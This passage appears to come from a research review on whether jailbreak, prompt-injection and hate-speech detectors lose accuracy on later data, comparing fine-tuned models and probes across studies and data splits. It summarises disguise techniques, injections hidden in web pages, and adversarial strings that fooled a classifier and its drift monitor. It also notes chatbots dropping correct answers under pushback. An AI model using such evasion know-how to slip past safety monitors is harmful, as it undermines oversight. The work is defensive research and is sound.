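| Weekly, on true labels | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.7% | −0.1 points |
| Weekly, on own labels | 99.8% | 95.6% | 94.6% | 4.2 points |

A detector retrained every week on true labels is never more than a week old, so the second row approximates how the models compare when newly trained. In that row, the fully tuned model trailed the head by 0.1 points, or about four of the roughly 3,500 later jailbreaks. When the researchers trained each model only once, the fully tuned model led by 1.6 points, or about 56 jailbreaks.

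The fully tuned model took the lead only as the detectors aged, which is the opposite of what Hand's argument implies. The result fits better with the account in which the simple learner has the wrong form. Retraining on recent prompts restored the performance the head had lost, as that account predicts, but it also restored nearly all of the smaller amount the fully tuned model had lost.

Flexibility alone did not prevent decline. TinyLlama was also fully tuned, yet its performance fell the most of the three on later data. The size and quality of the underlying model may matter more than how many of its weights training changes, so the fairest comparison is between the two detectors built on the same 3B model.

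The case for the flexible model is still weak. Its score of 98.0% has a margin of ±2 points, and the head's 96.4% falls within that range. The head and TinyLlama were each run only once, so their margins are unknown, and ten more runs of the head might erase the flexible model's lead or double it.

The first two rows of the table also differ in the amount of training data, not only in age. The detectors trained once had only a month of prompts, while by December the retrained ones had learned from about ten times as many. The head may have trailed in the first row because it needed more examples. If so, it would also have trailed on held-out prompts from the first month. The amount of data seems to have mattered little for the fully tuned model at this threshold, since it caught 98.0% whether it started with a week or a month of prompts. Piet and colleagues did not report the same check for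 the head, or first-month scores for each model.

Calculating a retained advantage requires those scores, and the gap between the weekly retrained detectors is too close to zero to use instead. All three models also caught nearly every jailbreak when newly trained, so none could lead by much.

The self-training results are easier to interpret because the labels make the difference. The head gained from weekly true labels but lost 0.8 points when trained on its own, and TinyLlama gained only 1.1. Both started with more errors than the fully tuned 3B model, so their labels passed more errors on. Piet and colleagues suggest that changing all of a small model's weights helps it adapt to drift, since TinyLlama at least improved. In practice, the fully tuned 3B model's largest advantage may be that it can safely label its own training data.

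### Held-out scores without a later period

Other researchers have published the scores missing here, but not scores on later data. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues, 2025) compared simple and flexible detectors on 30 random splits. The fully fine-tuned model was BERT, an older and much smaller language model with 110 million weights. It had an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.954 for logistic regression on word frequencies and 0.987 for boosted trees on the same frequencies.

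Logistic regression on the features of a frozen BERT did worse still, at 0.912. Full tuning therefore beat a simple learner built on the same model by 0.085, whereas Piet and colleagues found no such advantage between fresh detectors. The likely reason is that a frozen BERT gives a simple learner much worse features than a frozen model 27 times its size does.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a similar result. A linear probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4 stopped attacks almost as well as a separate classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and better than a smaller fine-tuned classifier. But the probe used a larger underlying model than either classifier and was trained on labels from another fine-tuned classifier, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of flexibility either.

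Hawkins and colleagues tried to simulate new attacks by training BERT on every type of jailbreak except one and testing it on the missing type. They repeated this for five types, and BERT caught between 92% and 100% of the jailbreaks. It did worst on prompts that make an ethical appeal, the type least like the others. But they ran this test only on BERT, so we can't tell whether it kept its lead over logistic regression. A classifier that was just over 80% accurate had labeled most of the jailbreaks by type, so some examples of each "missing" type probably stayed in the training data.

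Harder versions of this test give worse results, though none of the following sorts attacks by date. In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026), a fine-tuned detector scored 100% on a random split, which did not reveal its weakness on withheld types of attack. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) found that LlamaGuard-8B, a widely used safety classifier, blocked 72% of plainly worded unsafe prompts but did substantially worse when an unfamiliar jailbreak disguised them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that no single probe design was best under every change of conditions, such as much longer inputs.

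### Why real detectors may lose more

Piet and colleagues sampled exploits in a way that probably understates the drift. Votes on JailbreakChat accumulated, and people had no reason to withdraw a vote when an exploit stopped working, so the simulated novices kept using old favorites for months. A detector trained on the first month had already seen those exploits word for word with other payloads.

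Suppose that 60% of the last month's jailbreaks reused exploits from the first month and that the detector still caught 99.8% of them. To catch 94.5% overall, it would need to catch about 87% of the rest. It would then miss about 13% of new exploits, more than twice its overall miss rate of 5.5%.

The payloads did not drift, because the researchers drew them at random from collections, regardless of date. Llama-3.2 was also released after every prompt in the dataset was, so its pretraining data may have included some of the "later" exploits.

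However, Piet and colleagues treated each exploit as new on the day its votes peaked, which may make detectors look worse on later data than they would be in practice. An exploit that was already circulating in March but peaked in June would be missing from their March training data, while a company watching its own traffic might have caught it early.

The largest omission is attacks unlike anything in the dataset. When Piet and colleagues tested their continuously updated detector on two kinds of computer-generated attack, it caught only about one in ten. The detector's age did not cause this failure, since retraining on ten months of human-written exploits had not prepared it for these attacks.

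Their remedy, active monitoring, tests whether an exploit also works with other harmful requests, regardless of how it is worded. If a prompt has produced a harmful response, the system replaces the harmful request in it with ten others, one at a time. It counts the prompt as a jailbreak if the new responses cover at least five kinds of harm. The method caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that worked, at a false positive rate of 1%, and its performance did not decline over the ten months. It also caught more than half of the automatically generated attacks that worked. But it runs only after a model has produced a harmful response, so it is better suited to finding new exploits to train the detector on than to blocking them.

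### Dated tests from 2026

No one appears to have repeated the nine-month comparison on newer jailbreaks. The closest recent test comes from Sangfor Technologies, a security company in Shenzhen that sells a guardrail, or safety classifier, to businesses. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the guardrail performed after the company deployed a new version on March 30, 2026. The guardrail is a fully fine-tuned model with 1.7 billion weights, trained on about 200,000 records.

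Between April and June, 15 kinds of threat got past the guardrail often enough to need attention. Ming and colleagues built test sets for six of them from real traffic. The table gives the March version's F1 score on each, along with the score of the version that the company retrained to handle it:

| Threat seen in April to June | March version | After retraining on it |
|---|---|---|
| Requests rewritten in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.7 |
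| Misinformation about territorial sovereignty | 21.6 | 99.0 |
| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 61.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 98.6 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 98.4 |
| Requests disguised in mathematical symbols | 58.0 | 97.0 |

The March version averaged 58 on these threats and 85 on six public safety benchmarks. This 27-point gap is much larger than the loss in the 2023 data, but it is not a fair estimate of drift. The company picked these threats because they had gone undetected, which biases the score downward. The benchmarks are also not held-out traffic from March, and F1 scores depend on the share of test prompts that are harmful.

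Three sizes of Qwen3Guard, an open model family from another developer, averaged between 57 and 66 on the same threats, although they were not used to determine which threats got past Sangfor's model. So the threats were hard for guardrails in general. This weakens the objection about selection but doesn't remove it, because Ming and colleagues chose examples that current guardrails struggle with.

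Half of the threats in the table are new ways to disguise a request, and half are subjects that the guardrail's training had not treated as harmful. The March version averaged 72 on the disguises and 45 on the subjects. When a company adds a subject to its list of harmful ones, a prompt that was acceptable in March can count as harmful in May. No learner trained in March could have predicted this change, which is called concept shift and which Piet and colleagues assumed does not occur.

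An F1 score also doesn't show whether a detector missed harmful prompts or flagged harmless ones. On role-play, the March version caught 97% of harmful prompts but flagged 67% of harmless ones. On gambling, it caught only 43% of harmful prompts. Self-training would have been a poor fix for either problem, because the detector would have labeled most harmless role-play as harmful and most harmful gambling requests as harmless. In Sangfor's system, staff instead confirm each new threat, and the system then generates about 4,000 labeled examples of it and retrains the model from scratch on all the examples so far, which takes 16 to 24 hours.

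Retraining on one threat did little to improve detection of others. Five rounds of updates on other threats raised the detector's score on mathematical symbols only from 58 to 69, whereas one round on mathematical symbols raised it to 97. Ming and colleagues did not test a simple learner, so their results show how badly a flexible detector can do on later threats but not whether it would still have beaten a simple one.

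The dataset collected for *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) could support a proper test of this question. It contains 32,187 prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a web page to hijack an AI agent that visits it. Each is labelled with the date a deployed browser agent encountered it, from September 2025 to September 2026. A fine-tuned model with 0.8 billion weights had an F1 score of 98.3 on the pages' HTML, but the main results use a single split into training and test pages and do not compare earlier with later attacks.

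Anyone using those dates should allow for how Chen and colleagues collected the attacks. They started with pages that an existing classifier or a list of suspicious phrases had flagged, so the dataset would miss any injection that escaped both. Those injections are the most likely to defeat a detector trained on older attacks.

They also measured how much attackers gain by adapting. Against seven AI agents, the original injections succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks. After an automated attacker revised them, using up to 64 attempts, they succeeded on 31% to 95%. These figures are for agents, not a detector, but they suggest that replaying recorded attacks, as every dated test so far has done, can badly understate what a determined attacker would achieve.

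### Noticing that the attacks have changed

If a detector's score on old prompts can't show how well it works now, a company could at least watch for signs that the attacks are new. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, cite the decline that Piet and colleagues measured as a reason to do so. Their test checks whether a stream of attack prompts could have come from any known attack method.

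For each known method, the system measures how far a new prompt's internal representation lies from typical examples. It then calculates

p = (1 + number of stored examples at least as far away) / (1 + number of stored examples)

If 4 of 99 stored examples are at least as far away, p is 5/100, or 0.05. For each known method, the system averages −log p over the last ten prompts. It then keeps the smallest average. A high value means that even the best-matching method fits the recent prompts poorly. Three high values in a row raise an alarm, so each decision depends on the last 12 prompts.

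This version detected 46% of unseen attack methods. An alternative that accumulates evidence from the whole stream detected 65%, but old prompts can keep affecting its decisions after the attacks change. When added to existing defenses, either version caught 7 to 10 percentage points more of the jailbreaks that would have succeeded. The researchers arranged the order of the attacks in these tests, without calendar dates.

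A detector can also behave differently on the same prompts. Many chatbots receive the current date in their system prompt, the hidden instructions at the start of a conversation. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) describes probes on the activations of Llama-3.2-3B, both simple regressions and small neural networks, with thresholds that gave 1% false positives under one date. When the researchers changed the date to 1963, most of the probes flagged 10% to 12% of the same harmless prompts. No company would use that date, but the experiment identifies a risk specific to probes that use the chatbot's activations. The date would not affect a separate detector that processes only the user's message.

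### Survival models of long conversations

AI safety researchers have also used Cox regression to study how many turns a chatbot lasts before it fails. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, compared it with a random survival forest. They asked nine language models questions on 39 subjects, kept the conversations that began with a correct answer, and then challenged the model up to eight times, for example by claiming that an expert disagreed. The event was the first wrong answer, and a conversation with no wrong answer by the eighth challenge was censored.

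They also fitted accelerated failure time models, in which each input stretches or shrinks the time to the event instead of multiplying the hazard. These are simple learners with a fixed formula. The table gives test results for the stronger of two Cox models, the forest and one of the accelerated failure time models:

| Model | C-index (higher is better) | Integrated Brier score (lower is better) |
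|---|---|---|
| Cox, with interactions | 0.868 | 0.343 |
| Random survival forest | 0.845 | 0.190 |
| Weibull accelerated failure time | 0.874 | 0.180 |

The forest ranked conversations slightly worse than Cox regression, much as flexible models often did in the benchmark by Burk and colleagues. The forest had a far better Brier score than Cox regression, but the simple Weibull model outperformed the forest on both measures.

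The Brier scores may be unreliable. A model that gave every conversation a 50% chance of surviving would score 0.25 at each round, yet Cox regression scored 0.446 by round eight. One accelerated failure time model scored 0.000 that round, which would mean it predicted every outcome perfectly. Li and colleagues note that some inputs violate the proportional hazards assumption, but that alone would hardly produce such extreme scores. They could arise if the calculation dropped the conversations that lasted all eight rounds. Every remaining conversation would have failed, so a model that predicted certain failure for everyone would get a perfect score. The forest's apparent lead over Cox regression may therefore be mostly an artifact.

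The study also does not test either survival model on later data. Li and colleagues chose a random 20% of conversations for testing, and because all nine chatbots faced the same questions, the same question could appear in both the training and test data. A test on later data might train the survival models on conversations with one year's chatbots and apply them to the next year's. The current models could not be used this way because they take the chatbot's identity as an input and would have no estimate for a new one.

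Two later studies use simpler survival methods. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) plots Kaplan–Meier curves, which estimate the share of conversations still safe after each turn, and *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) adds a logistic regression for the hazard at each step. Neither compares a flexible survival model with Cox regression, on later conversations or any others.

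## Do classifiers of abusive and harmful text lose accuracy on later text?

Classifiers of abusive and harmful text usually lose accuracy on later text, but part of the reported decline comes from hateful posts becoming rarer, which lowers some scores even if a classifier is as good as before. These classifiers detect abusive or harmful posts, not attempts to defeat a safeguard. On later posts, the flexible learner's advantage over the simple one shrank in some datasets and grew in others.

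### What changes over time

Online topics, slang and targets of abuse change over time. *No Time Like the Present* (Justen, Müller and Niemann, 2022) studied reader comments on a German newspaper's website and lists "corona" as a word new since its training period. The word appeared 3,019 times in March and April 2020. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) gives "gammon", a British word for ham that became a political insult, as an example of changing slang. The targets of abuse also shift with the news, as when some terms for Asian people became more offensive during the pandemic.

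Concept shift can also come from the policy that defines harm, for example when a newspaper decides to reject fewer comments.

### Italian tweets about immigrants

Florio, Basile and colleagues (2020) made the first of two older comparisons in *Time of Your Hate*. Their simple learner was a linear support vector machine (SVM), which classifies a text by a weighted sum of its features. Their flexible learner was AlBERTo, a version of BERT pretrained on Italian tweets. They trained the SVM and fine-tuned AlBERTo on 11,009 tweets from 2015 to 2017, then tested both on about 2,000 tweets from each of six later months. The scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and for other tweets.

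| Test month | Hateful tweets | SVM | AlBERTo | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2018 | 32.5% | 0.640 | 0.680 | 0.040 |
| October 2018 | 17.1% | 0.617 | 0.674 | 0.057 |
| November 2018 | 15.8% | 0.579 | 0.642 | 0.063 |
| December 2018 | 15.9% | 0.578 | 0.628 | 0.050 |
| January 2019 | 9.8% | 0.560 | 0.610 | 0.050 |
| February 2019 | 8.6% | 0.517 | 0.587 | 0.070 |

On hateful tweets alone, F1 fell by 0.284 for the SVM and 0.227 for AlBERTo. Justen and colleagues later said a drop of this size is enough to cripple a classifier in practice. But the share of hateful tweets fell by almost three-quarters over the same months, and F1 falls when the class it measures becomes rarer.

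The published precision and recall imply that in September the SVM caught 60% of hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 30% of the others, while AlBERTo caught 54% and wrongly flagged 17%. If those rates had stayed the same until February, the smaller share of hateful tweets alone would have lowered macro F1 to 0.53 for the SVM and 0.60 for AlBERTo, almost exactly the actual scores. AlBERTo's advantage grew for the same reason, because the SVM's false alarms lower F1 more when hate is rare. Neither classifier became worse at separating hateful tweets from others during these six months.

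The fall in the share of hateful tweets may be partly due to labeling errors. Florio and colleagues suspected that annotators labeled the 2019 tweets inconsistently because the annotation guidelines used examples from earlier years.

Both classifiers may already have lost accuracy before September 2018, and the study has no random split that would show how much. It does include versions trained on newer tweets and tested on the same months. These are the average macro F1 scores from October to February:

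| Training tweets | SVM | AlBERTo | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11,009 from 2015 to 2017 | 0.570 | 0.628 | 0.058 |
| About 2,000 from the month before | 0.612 | 0.679 | 0.067 |
| All months since September 2018 | 0.625 | 0.689 | 0.064 |
| All months since September 2018, plus the old tweets | 0.625 | 0.678 | 0.053 |

Both classifiers scored higher when trained on 2,000 recent tweets than on 11,000 old ones. AlBERTo's lead over the SVM was nearly as large with the old training data as with the new, so the age of the data hurt both about equally. Adding the old tweets to the recent ones lowered AlBERTo's score and left the SVM's unchanged. The SVM may have scored lower than AlBERTo partly because Florio and colleagues kept its default settings but tuned the number of training rounds for AlBERTo.

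### Random and chronological splits compared

*Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (Jin, Mu and colleagues, 2023) provides the missing random splits, using five datasets of social media posts. The simple learner was logistic regression on word counts. The flexible learner was fine-tuned RoBERTa (a successor to BERT) for English and fine-tuned BERT for the other languages. The table gives macro F1 out of 100, with advantages calculated before rounding.

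| Dataset | Random: logistic | Random: fine-tuned | Advantage | Later: logistic | Later: fine-tuned | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, sexism and racism, 2013–2016 | 79.2 | 83.3 | 4.1 | 63.2 | 66.3 | 3.2 |
| English, general abuse, ten days in 2017 | 84.2 | 88.5 | 4.3 | 85.4 | 88.0 | 2.6 |
| Chinese, sexism, 2012–2020 | 73.0 | 77.5 | 4.5 | 68.5 | 76.8 | 8.3 |
| Spanish, hate speech, 2017 | 70.6 | 73.4 | 2.8 | 71.8 | 72.7 | 0.8 |
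| Italian, hate speech, 2015–2017 | 75.4 | 74.9 | −0.5 | 71.7 | 65.1 | −6.6 |

The fine-tuned model's average advantage fell from 3.0 points to 1.7, but this apparent support for Hand's argument comes almost entirely from the Italian dataset. Without that dataset, the average goes from 3.9 to 3.7. The Italian test sets have only 506 tweets each, about 79 of them hateful, judging by the published scores. BERT caught about 40 of the hateful tweets in the random split and 25 in the chronological one, so the result depends on about 15 tweets.

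The advantage shrank by 1.8 points in the ten-day dataset, although language can hardly have changed much in ten days. This suggests how much the advantage can change for reasons other than age. In the English dataset that spans almost three years, it shrank by only 0.9 points.

Jin and colleagues kept the share of abusive posts the same in every split by taking the latest 15% of abusive posts and the latest 15% of harmless posts separately. A drop in the share of abusive posts therefore can't explain these results. But the abusive and harmless posts may come from different dates, which the rules for testing malware detectors forbid.

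On the three-year English dataset, both learners lost about 16 or 17 points, mainly because many of the later abusive tweets insulted contestants on *My Kitchen Rules*, an Australian cooking show whose hashtag the dataset's creators had used as a search term. Annotators who knew the show recognized the insults as sexist, but a classifier trained on earlier tweets would not have learned to associate the contestants' names with women or with abuse.

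The Chinese dataset covers eight years, but BERT lost less than a point on it. Its creators had searched for general terms such as "feminism" rather than particular events. Logistic regression still lost 4.5 points, probably because a model based on word counts can't use a word absent from its training data. BERT can use such a word if it learned in pretraining that the word resembles a familiar one.

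Pretraining on related material helped in English too. Other researchers had already trained a RoBERTa model on 11 datasets of hateful and toxic text. On the three-year dataset, it scored 8.5 points higher than logistic regression in the random split and 11.6 points higher in the chronological split. But the model dates from 2020, so its earlier training may have covered some of the topics in the later tweets. It still detected only 40% of the later abusive tweets, compared with 84% in the random split.

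Jin and colleagues tried to make the classifier more robust by deleting words tied to particular topics. Its score on later tweets fell from 74.7 to 72.1. Its score on the random split fell further, so the gap between the two shrank from 12.9 points to 9.7.

They also tested OpenAssistant, a chatbot with 30 billion weights, without training it on any of these tweets, so outdated labels could not have reduced its accuracy on later ones. On the random split of the three-year dataset, it scored 64.3, far behind logistic regression. On the chronological split, it scored 71.5 and beat both logistic regression and the ordinary RoBERTa. The later tweets also contained more swear words, which probably made them easier for it to classify.

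### Testing old and new training data on the same comments

Jin and colleagues' random and chronological splits have different test posts, so one set may be harder. Justen and colleagues avoided this problem by testing two classifiers on the same newspaper comments. They trained one classifier on comments from November 2018 to November 2019, and the other on an equal number drawn from the whole period from November 2018 to June 2020. The test comments came from the last eight months of that period.

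The classifier trained only on older data had an F1 score of 0.590, and the other had 0.632. The gap between them grew from 0.04 in November 2019 to 0.10 in June 2020. This is good evidence that using only older training data lowered performance. However, the labels were moderators' real decisions, so the newspaper's standards may have changed along with its readers' language.

Justen and colleagues used software that searches through 15 kinds of classifier and combines the best, much as a super learner does. This makes it a flexible learner, but they did not run a simple one for comparison, so any advantage from flexibility can't be measured.

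### Language models as moderators

The classifiers in these studies are from the generation of BERT and competing models, which platforms are now replacing. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) reports that Perspective, Alphabet's widely used toxicity scorer, is being retired and that platforms are turning to large language models prompted with their moderation policies. Services like Perspective could also change without notice. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) cites evidence that Perspective's scores varied enough between evaluation periods to change the ranking of the models it was used to assess.

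Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. GPT-4o did best overall, but its F1 score on hateful posts fell from 0.76 in 2017 to 0.60 in 2022. They attribute such declines to models relying on older meanings of words.

Hateful posts became rarer here too. Their share fell from about 50% to 29%, judging by the scores of one of the smallest models, which never labeled a post as hateful. Even if GPT-4o had kept its 2017 error rates, this change would have lowered its F1 score to about 0.64, which accounts for roughly four-fifths of the decline. All the posts also predate October 2023, when GPT-4o's training data ends, so this does not test the model on text from after its training.

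In a second experiment, Di Bonaventura and colleagues isolated the effect of new vocabulary by using 341 pairs of sentences that differed only in whether they used a recently coined term or an older equivalent. Both sentences in a pair had the same meaning, so they should have received the same label. GPT-4o changed its label on 9.4% of the pairs and Perspective on 2.9%.

*ParsHate* (Bokaei, Magdy and Webber, 2026) tests newer models on 10,000 Persian tweets from 2013 to 2022. A version of Llama 3 fine-tuned on tweets from 2020 to early 2023 had an F1 score of 88 on the 2022 tweets but only 58 on those from 2013. Bokaei and colleagues suggest that drift, here backward in time, may explain the difference. But GPT-5, which was not trained on Persian hate speech datasets for the task, had a similar drop, from 91 to 60. The fine-tuned model led GPT-5 by an average of 6.8 points on tweets from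 2013 to 2017 and 6.7 on those from 2018 to 2022. The early tweets therefore seem to be harder for any model, whatever the age of its training data.

Neither study gave the models a platform's written policy and then tested them on posts from after their training, so neither shows how well a current moderator that works from a written policy would remain accurate on later posts. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) did test models on written policies, but it describes the effect of policy changes on their decisions as an open question.

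### When the policy changes and the posts do not

A new policy can shrink an advantage without any change in the posts. Suppose two classifiers label 95% and 91% of posts correctly, and a new policy reverses the correct label of 20% of posts. If a classifier with accuracy a makes errors equally often on those posts and on the rest, its new accuracy is

0.8a + 0.2(1 − a) = 0.2 + 0.6a

The two classifiers' accuracies fall to 77% and 74.6%, and the better classifier's advantage falls from 4 points to 2.4. It loses more accuracy because it had matched the old policy more closely.

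Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Case as Judge*, measured the effect of a real revision. They collected 50,000 posts about hostility between men and women from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu. Moderators had sorted the posts into four risk levels. The revision added exemptions that changed the labels of 10,000 posts. The table gives recall, the share of posts at each level that a system labeled correctly, averaged over the four levels.

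| System | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, fully fine-tuned | 76.6% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5, with the policy in its prompt | 49.8% | 46.1% |
| CaseLaw | 83.9% | 82.8% |

The fine-tuned model's lead over the prompted model shrank only from 27 points to 20, even though it had learned from outdated labels. A written policy is easy to replace, but the prompted model applied it poorly both before and after the revision. *Policy Over Purpose* found a similar weakness in an audit of how moderation systems treat reclaimed slurs, where adding explicit definitions to a prompt changed the models' justifications more than their decisions.

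CaseLaw, which Lu and colleagues developed, compares each post with 40,000 labeled precedents and takes a vote among the most similar ones. When the policy changes, staff update the precedents' labels without changing the models. CaseLaw was the only system whose performance did not decline, but it used new labels that the fine-tuned model did not have. A fairer comparison would retrain the fine-tuned model on those labels.

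### Can a monitor notice the change?

Labels for new posts often arrive late, so Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tried to detect a shift from a classifier's scores alone. The monitor compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with an earlier reference set and raises an alarm when the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is large enough. This statistic is the largest difference between the shares of the two sets that fall below the same score. For example, if 90% of the reference scores but only 60% of the recent ones are below 0.5, the statistic is at least 0.30.

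In the most relevant test, Leong gave the classifiers 500 harmless prompts followed by real jailbreak prompts from public collections. The monitor flagged the shift in all ten runs with Llama Guard and in seven of ten with a fine-tuned DeBERTa, after an average of 33 jailbreak prompts. Each classifier's runs used different combinations of window size and random seed.

Leong set the onset artificially at prompt 501, did not use the prompts' dates, and states that this did not test natural change over time. An alarm also doesn't show that accuracy has fallen. When harmful prompts suddenly replace harmless ones, even a perfect classifier's scores jump, and the monitor should raise an alarm at once.

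A classifier that attackers have fooled may produce no such jump. Leong tested this with 22 prompts in which added strings of characters had made DeBERTa score harmful requests as safe. The monitor on DeBERTa's scores missed the attack in 38 of 40 runs. When Leong varied the harmless traffic by mixing in prompts from other sources, such as coding and creative writing, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%.

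## Which ways of splitting the data hide the loss, and which reveal it?

A jailbreak detector usually scores better on prompts that resemble its training data, and researchers control that resemblance when they split a dataset into training and test prompts. Some splits put copies of the same exploit on both sides, which hides losses that would appear in use. Others withhold so much from training that the measured loss may be larger than a few months would cause.

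### One set of exploits, seven splits

Suppose the company with two detectors has 80 jailbreak prompts from one year, some found on a public forum and the rest from a bounty program, which pays outsiders to report jailbreaks. The prompts use five exploits from three families, where exploits in the same family rely on the same trick. The table shows how many prompts used each exploit in each quarter.

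| Exploit | Family | Source | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Oct–Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Role-play | Forum | 10 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| B | Role-play | Bounty | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| C | Cipher | Forum | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| D | Cipher | Forum | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| E | Request split across code files | Bounty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Suppose also that the share of jailbreaks each detector catches, at a fixed false positive rate, depends only on what its training data contained:

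| Test prompt | Fine-tuned model | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit already in the training data | 100% | 90% |
| New exploit from a family in the training data | 90% | 85% |
| New family | 40% | 50% |

All of these rates are invented, including the fine-tuned model's weakness on new families. They stay the same all year, so any change in its advantage comes from the mix of test prompts. These are the results under seven designs, two of which produce several scores:

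| Design | Fine-tuned model | Linear probe | Advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random prompts | 100% | 90% | 10 |
| Each exploit left out in turn | 83.8% | 80.6% | 3.1 |
| Each source left out in turn | 61.9% | 65.3% | −3.4 |
| Each family left out in turn | 40% | 50% | −10 |
| Train on January–June, test on July–December | 80% | 77.5% | 2.5 |
| Moving boundary: test on April–June | 95% | 87.5% | 7.5 |
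| Moving boundary: test on July–September | 95% | 87.5% | 7.5 |
| Moving boundary: test on October–December | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Train on January–June, later prompts from old families | 93.3% | 86.7% | 6.7 |
| Train on January–June, later prompts from the new family | 40% | 50% | −10 |

The advantage runs from +10 to −10 points for the same two detectors.

### Random prompts

A random split measures only how well the detector will do on more prompts of the same kind from the same months. It keeps training rows out of the test set, but not near-copies of them. In the example, every test prompt matches a training prompt except for its payload.

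Real datasets contain many such twins. The detector in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* scored 100% on a random split in which 70.1% of the test prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt. This overlap was hard to avoid because many of the prompts came from 12 task templates and 48 short documents. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) compares models that judge whether a chatbot's response is harmful, using data in which 16 chatbots each answered every question. A random split would put one chatbot's answer to a question in the training set and another's in the test set, so a model could score well by memorizing which questions tend to produce harmful answers.

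Malware collections have the same problem because people repackage an app with trivial changes and release it under a new name. In *Better Call Graphs*, Hossain, Guo and colleagues (2025) treated two apps as duplicates if the maps of their internal function calls matched exactly on six measures, such as the number of functions and the number of calls. Removing duplicates, their last cleaning step, cut the collection from about 50,000 apps to 10,057. Apps that differed by a single function would still have counted as distinct.

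Copies shared between the training and test sets probably help a flexible learner more than a simple one, since a fully fine-tuned model can memorize the wording of an exploit more easily than a probe can. If so, a random split overstates the flexible learner's advantage as well as both learners' scores.

### Keeping copies together

Putting all copies of an exploit on the same side of the split keeps repeated wording from leaking between training and test data, so the test measures whether the detector can recognize an exploit it has never seen. *Do Encoders Suffice?* similarly keeps all answers to one question together. In *DriftNet* (2026), which concerns attacks on AI agents, no task template appears in more than one part of the data.

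Grouping prompts is easy when the company knows which exploit each one uses. Otherwise it has to compare their text. Goehausen and Sousa (2026) do this in *Gate AI*, a test of their own company's detector. They cut each prompt into overlapping strings of five characters. The Jaccard similarity of two prompts is the number of strings they share divided by the number that occur in either. They put prompts with a similarity of about 0.8 or more in the same group.

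Grouping prompts by the strings they share works better for long exploits than for short ones. If a 1,000-character exploit appears in two prompts with different 60-character payloads, the prompts share about 1,000 of 1,120 strings, a similarity of 0.89, so they stay together. If the exploit has only 200 characters, the similarity falls to 200/320, or 0.63, and the copies can end up on opposite sides of the split. Goehausen and Sousa add that the method also misses paraphrases, translations and encoded versions. They take their main results from an ordinary random split and use the grouped split as a check.

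Even without duplicates, a dataset can leak information between training and test sets if recordings of one subject, device or session fall on both sides of the split, because a model can then recognize the source instead of the class. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026), which audits a collection of time-series datasets, checks for this separately from duplicates. Prompts from one prolific attacker could leak in the same way through the attacker's phrasing, even if every exploit were different.

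Payloads can also leak from the training data into the test data. *The Model's Tell* (2026), which covers attacks that extract confidential text from a chatbot, uses three test sets: one with new text and familiar attack templates, one with familiar text and new templates, and one with both new. The same arrangement would show whether a jailbreak detector had memorized exploits or payloads.

Grouping by exploit ignores dates. When the company leaves out exploit A, which appeared in January, the detector trains on exploit B from the same family, which no detector built in January could have learned from because it didn't appear until April. The advantage under this design is 3.1 points, close to the 2.5 points under the temporal split, but only by coincidence. The temporal split tests more prompts from a new family, which lowers the advantage, and some copies, which raise it.

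### Leaving out a whole dataset

Most public collections of jailbreaks combine several datasets, each with its own formatting, topics and labeling rules. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested how much detectors depend on these differences. Fomin combined 18 datasets, containing about 105,000 prompts in total, and fitted linear probes to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. In ordinary cross-validation, which mixes prompts from all the datasets, the probe's AUROC was 0.996. When Fomin held out each dataset in turn and trained on the rest, the AUROC was 0.912, so the ordinary split had inflated the score by 8.4 points. For probes on three other language models, the gap was between 8.0 and 16.5 points.

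One reason is that six of the datasets contained only attacks and five only harmless prompts, so identifying one of these datasets was enough to determine the label. A linear classifier using the same activations identified the correct dataset for 89% of prompts. But accuracy also fell on datasets with both kinds of prompt, from 94.5% to 69.1% on one that was half attacks, but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another.

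The probe is a simple learner, so simplicity doesn't protect against this loss. Fomin also trained a small neural network on the same activations, and it had a lower AUROC than the probe on left-out datasets (0.841). But the evidence that flexibility hurt on new sources is weaker than it appears from the two AUROCs. The network was more accurate than the probe on 11 of the 17 test sets (Fomin had merged two of the 18), tied on two and less accurate on four. On one large set of emails with hidden instructions, though, it caught 46% of attacks and the probe caught 71%. Each AUROC also pools scores from 17 separately trained versions of the detector, and these scores may not share a scale.

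Leaving out a dataset tests the detectors on a new source, which can differ in ways that later data from the same source may not. Prompts to the company's chatbot arrive in much the same format in October as in January, and the same staff may label them, so unfamiliar formatting would do little to worsen the detectors' results. This test can also miss changes that time does bring. Fomin's splits ignore dates, so a probe tested on an old dataset may have trained on newer ones that contain the same exploits or their successors. Fomin warns that the result can overstate or understate performance in real use, depending on the datasets.

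### Leaving out a whole family

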